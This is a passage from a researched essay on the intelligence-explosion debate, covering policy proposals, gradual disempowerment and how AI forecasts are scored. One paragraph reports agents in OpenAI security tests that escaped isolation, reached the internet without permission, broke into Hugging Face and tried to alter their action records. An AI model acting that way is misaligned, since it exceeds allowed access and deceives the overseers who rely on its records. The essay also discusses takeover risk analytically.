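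The rival must also be unable to copy the leader, and the leader must be able to turn better AI into power. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve the balance of power, and cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. But they note that even the prospect of a decisive lead could do harm, because a state that expects to fall hopelessly behind has a reason to attack first.

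### Several hard problems at once

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring a set of "grand challenges", including new weapons, automated armies, mass persuasion, the legal status of AI systems that might be conscious, and claims to resources in space. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. On that view, misaligned superintelligence would take over, while aligned superintelligence would solve every other problem.

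Some of these problems would arrive before superintelligence could help solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and any superintelligence built later would then work for that group. Some solutions are also available only for a limited time. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has little reason to share.

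Solving one of these problems can also make another worse. Merging all advanced AI work into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

These problems would all arrive together only if AI sped up technology in general. The need for clinical trials, factories and rockets might delay some of them, so the problems most likely to arrive at once are those that need only software, such as cyberattacks and persuasion.

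### The September 2026 white paper

Chan and colleagues' white paper drew attention partly because of its authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI methods, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Some of their employers are trying to automate the research that the paper warns about.

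In the best-known scenario, AI takes over all AI research, and within about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of advances then takes about five weeks. The figures come from Jones's equation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

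4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and by then the pace has risen more than tenfold.

The estimate of λ is odd, because in Jones's model researchers get in each other's way and λ can't exceed 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same return to research lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which doesn't rule out the scenario. The return to research matters more, and in two of the three fields its 90% range extends below 1, the threshold for acceleration. The equation also reaches infinity less than two months after the tenfold point, which is a good reason not to trust it that far.

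They also estimate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough to match 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

Four things could prevent the explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't take over, and steps that simply take time. The supply of internet text, for example, is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress after 2028, though this matters less in mathematics and programming, where AI can learn from its own attempts. Training runs can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far developers could work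 around this delay. They conclude that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are likely approaching it.

They ask governments for three kinds of measures:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| See what is happening | Standard reports on how much AI research AI does, how fast capability is rising and what has gone wrong; independent auditors inside companies |
| Steer and constrain it | Safety requirements for continuing; isolated computer systems; ways to pause particular work; tools to check that countries keep agreements |
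| Prepare society | Emergency plans; medical defences against new diseases; rules that keep governments' own AI within the law |

GovAI's summary of the paper also calls for a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities. Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

### A tenfold speed-up that lasts one year

These dangers may not depend on the more extravagant forecasts. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for one year and then returned to normal, nothing would approach infinity, people would age as before, and no machine would leave the solar system.

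| Concern | At the ordinary pace | During the tenfold year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | AI advances by six months during a six-month safety review | It advances by five years |
| Size of jumps | A model released every three months brings three months of progress | It brings 30 months of progress |
| Inherited flaws | Developers build one new generation during a six-month audit | They may build up to ten |
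| A three-month lead | The rival is three months of progress behind | It falls 30 months of progress behind |
| Problems at once | One year's new problems | Up to ten years' new problems |

A company could avoid the larger jumps by releasing models ten times as often, but people would then have about nine days to learn from each one.

The lead is temporary. If the rival's own year of tenfold progress starts three months after the leader's, the gap grows to 30 months of ordinary progress, stays there for nine months, and shrinks back to three once the leader slows down. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used those months to do something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's defences or overthrowing a government. Similarly, people could use the years after the speed-up to repair any damage that wasn't permanent.

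All five concerns require AI that is already close to being able to cause serious harm, but none requires singular growth, a transhumanist future or an Omega Point. If AI had progressed ten times as fast for a year starting in 1995, the result would have been the AI of 2005, which would have put few people in danger.

### The same harms without an explosion

Slow progress in AI might lead to a similar outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any single transformative advance in AI. Governments now need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to listen to the public. If AI does more of this work every year, that reason weakens, even though each step may look sensible and nobody votes to hand over control.

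*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which people lose paid work as AI use spreads and then can't afford basic needs. The remedies lie mostly outside AI companies, in how society adopts AI and provides for the people it displaces. Auditors who watched only for an intelligence explosion would miss this danger.

Power could become concentrated slowly too. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. A loyal automated army would remove that check even if it took thirty years to build.

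Developers have also lost control of AI agents at today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave computer security tests to about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions.

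Those who treat an intelligence explosion as a separate danger can reply that slow change leaves time to act. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that if progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems, and the United States and China could then agree not to build superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less sure that people would notice, because a series of modest advances may never produce a moment of alarm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that both gradual and sudden scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI.

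The objection shows that preventing an explosion would not be enough to make AI safe. It doesn't show that speed is harmless, since a parliament is more likely to ban automated armies if it has thirty years to do it rather than thirty weeks.

### Attention to present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the whole debate in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, which they link to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both draw money and talent to this pursuit, while companies avoid responsibility for harms such as discriminatory software and low pay for data workers. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose, because engineers can test these properly.

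Some evidence goes against the claim about attention. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. But the experiments measured public concern, and legislators' time and research budgets may be more limited.

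The two sets of problems also overlap. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without known harm. Investigating them is worthwhile whether or not an explosion follows. Gebru and Torres's remedy would also rule out the general-purpose systems that an explosion needs, so they object less to restraint than to the reasons people give for it.

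### Small probabilities and vast stakes

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. By this reasoning, almost any project that might slightly reduce the risk would matter more than almost anything else a government could do.

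Bostrom had illustrated the problem himself in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A method that can be exploited so easily has something wrong with it, though philosophers disagree about what. The method is also of little practical use here, because nobody can tell whether a given AI policy lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point or raises it by as much.

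The case for precaution can also rest on the next few decades alone, and MacAskill and Moorhouse define their grand challenges so that they matter even to someone who cares about nothing later. Suppose an explosion has a 5% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. The expected death toll is about 800,000 people now alive. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts might put the chance of an explosion at 0.5%, which lowers the toll to 80,000. A precaution that removed a hundredth of the risk would save 8,000 lives on average in the first case and 800 in the second. Either figure could justify some auditing, but neither would justify a precaution regardless of its burdens.

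### Resilience and the precautions both camps could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than build policy around one scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands to stop misuse would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If the explosion never came, society would have accepted these drawbacks for nothing.

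MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They favour measures that improve decisions in general, because nobody in 1925 could have listed the problems of the next hundred years. But resilience isn't enough on its own, because it can't help with a harm from which there is no recovery. It also takes years to build, which gives both camps a reason to start early.

People who fear an intelligence explosion and those who doubt one can most easily agree on the need for better information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures about how far AI has automated AI research. Mandatory reporting would give those who fear an explosion a warning, and give sceptics the evidence to show that none is under way. Both camps could also support measures that would be useful even if AI stopped improving: incident reporting, stronger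 defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, help for displaced workers, and training for officials who will have to use AI in an emergency.

Limits on AI development itself are much harder to agree on. Ord mentions monthly caps on capability growth, compulsory pauses and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. These measures would have large downsides if runaway progress was never going to happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider speeding up work on algorithms now to leave less room for a sudden jump later, though this gamble could appall people in either camp.

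A conditional rule might reduce the disagreement between sceptics and those who fear an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. If governments attached a speed limit to such a trigger, sceptics would expect the limit never to take effect, and those who fear an explosion would have the rule ready before they needed it. The two sides would still have to agree on how to measure the trigger and who could inspect the companies' records.

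## How the two kinds of forecast are tested

A rule that takes effect only after a trigger helps only if people can tell whether the trigger is getting closer. That is hard because nobody has seen either an intelligence explosion or human-level AI spreading through an economy without one. People therefore judge the forecasts indirectly, by scoring the forecasters' earlier predictions, comparing the forecasts with the past, arguing over who has to prove what, and trying to name observations that would favour one view over the other.

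### Kurzweil's dated predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to check his predictions. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to rate 172 of the predictions for 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

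His predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 of them, choosing plainly false about half the time and true or weakly true about a quarter of the time. Everyone agreed that he was wrong about three-dimensional phone calls and convincing virtual touch. But he was right that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used, which few people expected in 1999.

These percentages depend on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so an easy prediction made up for a bold one that failed. A fairer test would compare Kurzweil with other people who answered the same questions in 1999, but nobody collected their answers. His most relevant prediction, that machines will match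 human intelligence by 2029, is not yet due. That date looked far too early to most researchers in 1999 but looks much less so now.

Collections of failed forecasts are even less informative. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The site leaves out enthusiasts who were right and sceptics who were wrong, so it can't show which group is more reliable.

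### AI 2027 and what happened

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not, so the arrival of superintelligence in 2029 would not prove them wrong.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. By August,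 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

In April 2026, a separate *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. The share rises to 87% (27 of 31) if we leave out the 22 predictions it listed as still emerging or not yet testable.

The most important prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February the group judged that the speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put it five months ahead of schedule in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model, updated less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. They now expect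 AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

Such a surprise should make them doubt the measurement as well as the model. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. A 2022 tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the specialists gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

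Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom already expected very rapid progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) covers a wider range of forecasters, including Todd himself. The table gives some results from all three sources.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
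| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | It did, in July 2025 |
| Share of very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) AI solves by the end of 2025 | 40% (survey of 421) | 40.7% |
| Share of cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) AI solves by the end of 2025 | 62% (same survey) | 82% |
| Share of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) AI solves by the end of 2025 | 88% (same survey) | 80.9% |
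| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion (same survey) | $30.4 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd writes regularly about the approach of human-level AI, and critics accused him in 2025 of believing the industry's hype. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. Heads of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though in his view not by a lot. What they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

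He also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who expected fast progress in AI have therefore predicted its abilities well, and people who expected slow change have predicted its economic effects well.

Accuracy on these questions is little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected a later date. Both views are compatible with the same benchmark scores a year ahead.

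### A sceptic's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he already counts this as correct because nobody has shown a robot that can reliably do even one of them.

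Like Kurzweil, Brooks grades his own predictions. Most of them are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they stay correct if it never happens. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one, but Brooks does not count it because remote staff can direct a car when its software can't handle a situation.

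He has a point, since a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars blocking junctions while they waited for people to confirm that it was safe to go. But he counts Waymo's cars as driverless when scoring another of his predictions, that such services would not reach 50 large cities before 2028, and counting them there doesn't hurt his score.

Brooks's more general claim has held up better. He argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale use and economic change each move at their own speed, and that people go wrong by assuming they move together. This fits the record so far. AI has improved faster at mathematics than most forecasters expected, while GDP has grown at about the same rate as before.

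### People who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers for a popular podcast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

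METR's report was one of Patel's reasons, but progress in mathematics was especially important to him. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from high school competitions. Two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mostly want a method that works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

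The weak point in this argument is that checking a formal proof takes far fewer resources than testing a new way to train a large model. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence about improvements that small experiments can test, but weaker evidence about other improvements. Epoch AI's own trial, in which models failed to match a recent training method developed by humans, also suggests that doing mathematics and improving AI training are different skills.

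Others revised their forecasts at about the same time. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, said AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these revisions are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what the companies had been saying.

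Most of these revisions rely heavily on the same report, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several people would have to reverse their revisions.

The pattern of a forecaster's revisions is also informative. The AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Movement in both directions is a good sign that forecasters are following the evidence, but three moves in the same direction within a year suggest that they may have been adjusting too slowly.

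### Which past to compare with

A forecaster can also ask what usually happens in similar cases, but the answer depends on which cases count as similar. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output took about 500 years to double after the year 1000, about 60 years after 1820 and about 15 years after 1950. Extending that series suggests that output will next double within a few years. But since the 1970s a doubling has taken more than 20 years, so a forecaster who starts there sees no acceleration. One who looks only at the United States sees income per person growing by about 2% a year for 150 years.

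The best-known accelerating curve is Heinz von Foerster's. In 1960 he and two colleagues fitted a simple equation to world population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, describes how they used 24 estimates from the start of the Christian era to 1958:

dN/dt = a·N^(1+k)

N is the population and k came out close to 1. This is the equation for self-improving AI with an exponent of about 2, so growth is singular. Its solution is approximately

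N = 179 billion ÷ (years left until November 13, 2026)

In von Foerster's equation, the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and becomes infinite on the last day. Von Foerster didn't believe this would happen. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he used the equation to get people's attention, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

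The curve worked well for more than thirty years, and in 1994 the population was slightly ahead of it. In 2000 the curve was still only about a tenth too high, but it predicted growth of 3.7% a year, and the real rate had fallen to about 1.3%. For 2020 it predicted more than 26 billion people, but there were fewer than 8 billion. The predicted date passed last month. Anyone who had watched the growth rate would have seen the failure coming decades before it was obvious in the totals. Likewise, an accelerating curve for AI has already failed if doubling times stop getting shorter, however high the latest score is.

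In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a feedback loop caused the acceleration. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. As Ord summarises it, Kremer found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over the last million years. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more inventors. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could restore the loop, because money could then buy machines that do research.

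That suggestion is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but the curves are a poor guide to dates. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data up to 2023 and finds that an accelerating curve fits only from about 1700 and reaches infinity in 2030. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that, with a small change to the exponent, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. In 2020, David Roodman published a median date of 2047, using a model that includes random shocks and was fitted to data on world output since 10,000 BC. Figures for the distant past are also largely guesswork, and a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps at the start of farming and of industry, might describe them about as well as one smooth curve.

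The 2% comparison also has problems. If American income had always grown at 2% a year to reach its current level of about $90,000, it would have been $33 a year in 1626, which nobody could live on. Growth of 2% must therefore have begun at some point, and it could also end. It has depended on large increases in the number of researchers and in years of schooling, neither of which can continue forever. Without AI, growth might fall below 2%, so AI could have a large effect even if growth stays at 2%.

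### Who has to prove what

Thorstad asks for extraordinary evidence because he already thinks an explosion is improbable. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 1% should then raise it to about 17%, and someone who had put it at 10% should raise it to about 69%. They can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to expect. Their starting figures depend mostly on which past they use for comparison, so this dispute partly continues the last one.

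People who expect explosive growth reply that 2% growth is the extraordinary forecast once AI can do what people do. During the 150 years of steady growth, companies could not manufacture workers. If they could, standard growth models imply that output would accelerate, so growth would stay at 2% only if something held it back by almost exactly the right amount.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the historical average alone. It is less effective against Jones and Tonetti, who explain how the tasks that AI and robots can't yet do would hold growth back. Anyone making the reply still has to show that machines will be able to do those tasks too. The reply also doesn't count against economists who already expect growth to rise to 3.5% if AI progresses rapidly.

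The dispute becomes easier if we ask about a particular period. For the next year or two, recent trends deserve a lot of weight, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Extending the trend in AI's abilities favours people who expect fast progress, while extending the trend in GDP favours people who expect slow change. For a world in which machines do nearly everything, there is no trend to extend, so both sides have to argue from a model.

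### Observations that would separate the views

The explosive forecast in the table is that AI-driven progress will take AI far past human level within months or a few years. The modest forecast is that the changes even human-level AI brings to growth, work and institutions will stay roughly within the historical range. The figures are rough guides because neither side has agreed on thresholds.

| Indicator | If the explosive forecast is right | If the modest forecast is right |
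|---|---|---|
| Yearly gains in AI capability when computing power stays fixed | They get larger as AI takes over the research | They get smaller as ideas become harder to find |
| Generation time | It keeps falling, from months to weeks | It stops falling, because training and testing take time |
| Open-ended research | AI regularly produces new methods that experts accept, without human direction | AI does the engineering, but people still choose the questions and judge the results |
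| American labour productivity growth | It passes 4% a year and keeps rising | It stays between about 1% and 3% |
| Time from discovery to use, outside software | It falls several-fold, so that new drugs reach patients in two or three years | It stays near ten years for most drugs |

The first indicator is the most direct test of whether progress can sustain its own acceleration, but no company has published it. A company could produce a rough version by freezing one team's computing budget for a year and tracking the team's results. A forecaster who expects only modest economic effects could still accept a rise in this indicator, because the bottlenecks might lie outside AI research.

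Generation time is different from the time between releases. The AI Futures Project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably different continuations of the same base model, so frequent releases don't necessarily mean that generation time is getting shorter.

Judges need to set the rules for tests of open-ended research in advance, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a success didn't count. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives one forecaster's attempt at such rules. One test was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems got perfect scores. Another, which no AI had clearly passed, was to write a text adventure from a one-paragraph request, with ten hours of play as good as a game the forecaster admires. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, also lists in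 advance the evidence that would change each of its verdicts.

Productivity and the time from discovery to use will change later. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year, so ordinary productivity figures for 2027 would not refute it.

The nearest dated test is the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers by the end of that year, and another gives 5%. If it happens, an onlooker should multiply the odds that the first person has the better model by ten, but if it doesn't, the onlooker should cut those odds only by about half. Failure to reach this milestone by the end of 2027 would therefore be much weaker evidence against the explosive forecast than success would be for it. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development,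 so a long pause would leave it untested.

### Why the Omega Point is different

None of these indicators tests an Omega Point. Tipler's version requires the universe to collapse, and astronomical data so far do not favour that. Even if astronomers found that the universe will collapse, nobody could check for billions of years whether life can steer the collapse and keep computing to the end.

Progress in AI provides very little evidence for the Omega Point theory, since even an intelligence explosion would supply only one of the ingredients the theory requires. A halt in AI progress wouldn't count against the theory either, because it allows billions of years for another attempt.

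A claim of this sort could still be true, but nobody can build a track record on it, and being right about AI in 2030 gives no reason to trust a forecaster about the end of the universe. The Omega Point is better treated as a conjecture in physics than as a forecast about AI, and it can't be more probable than the cosmology it depends on.
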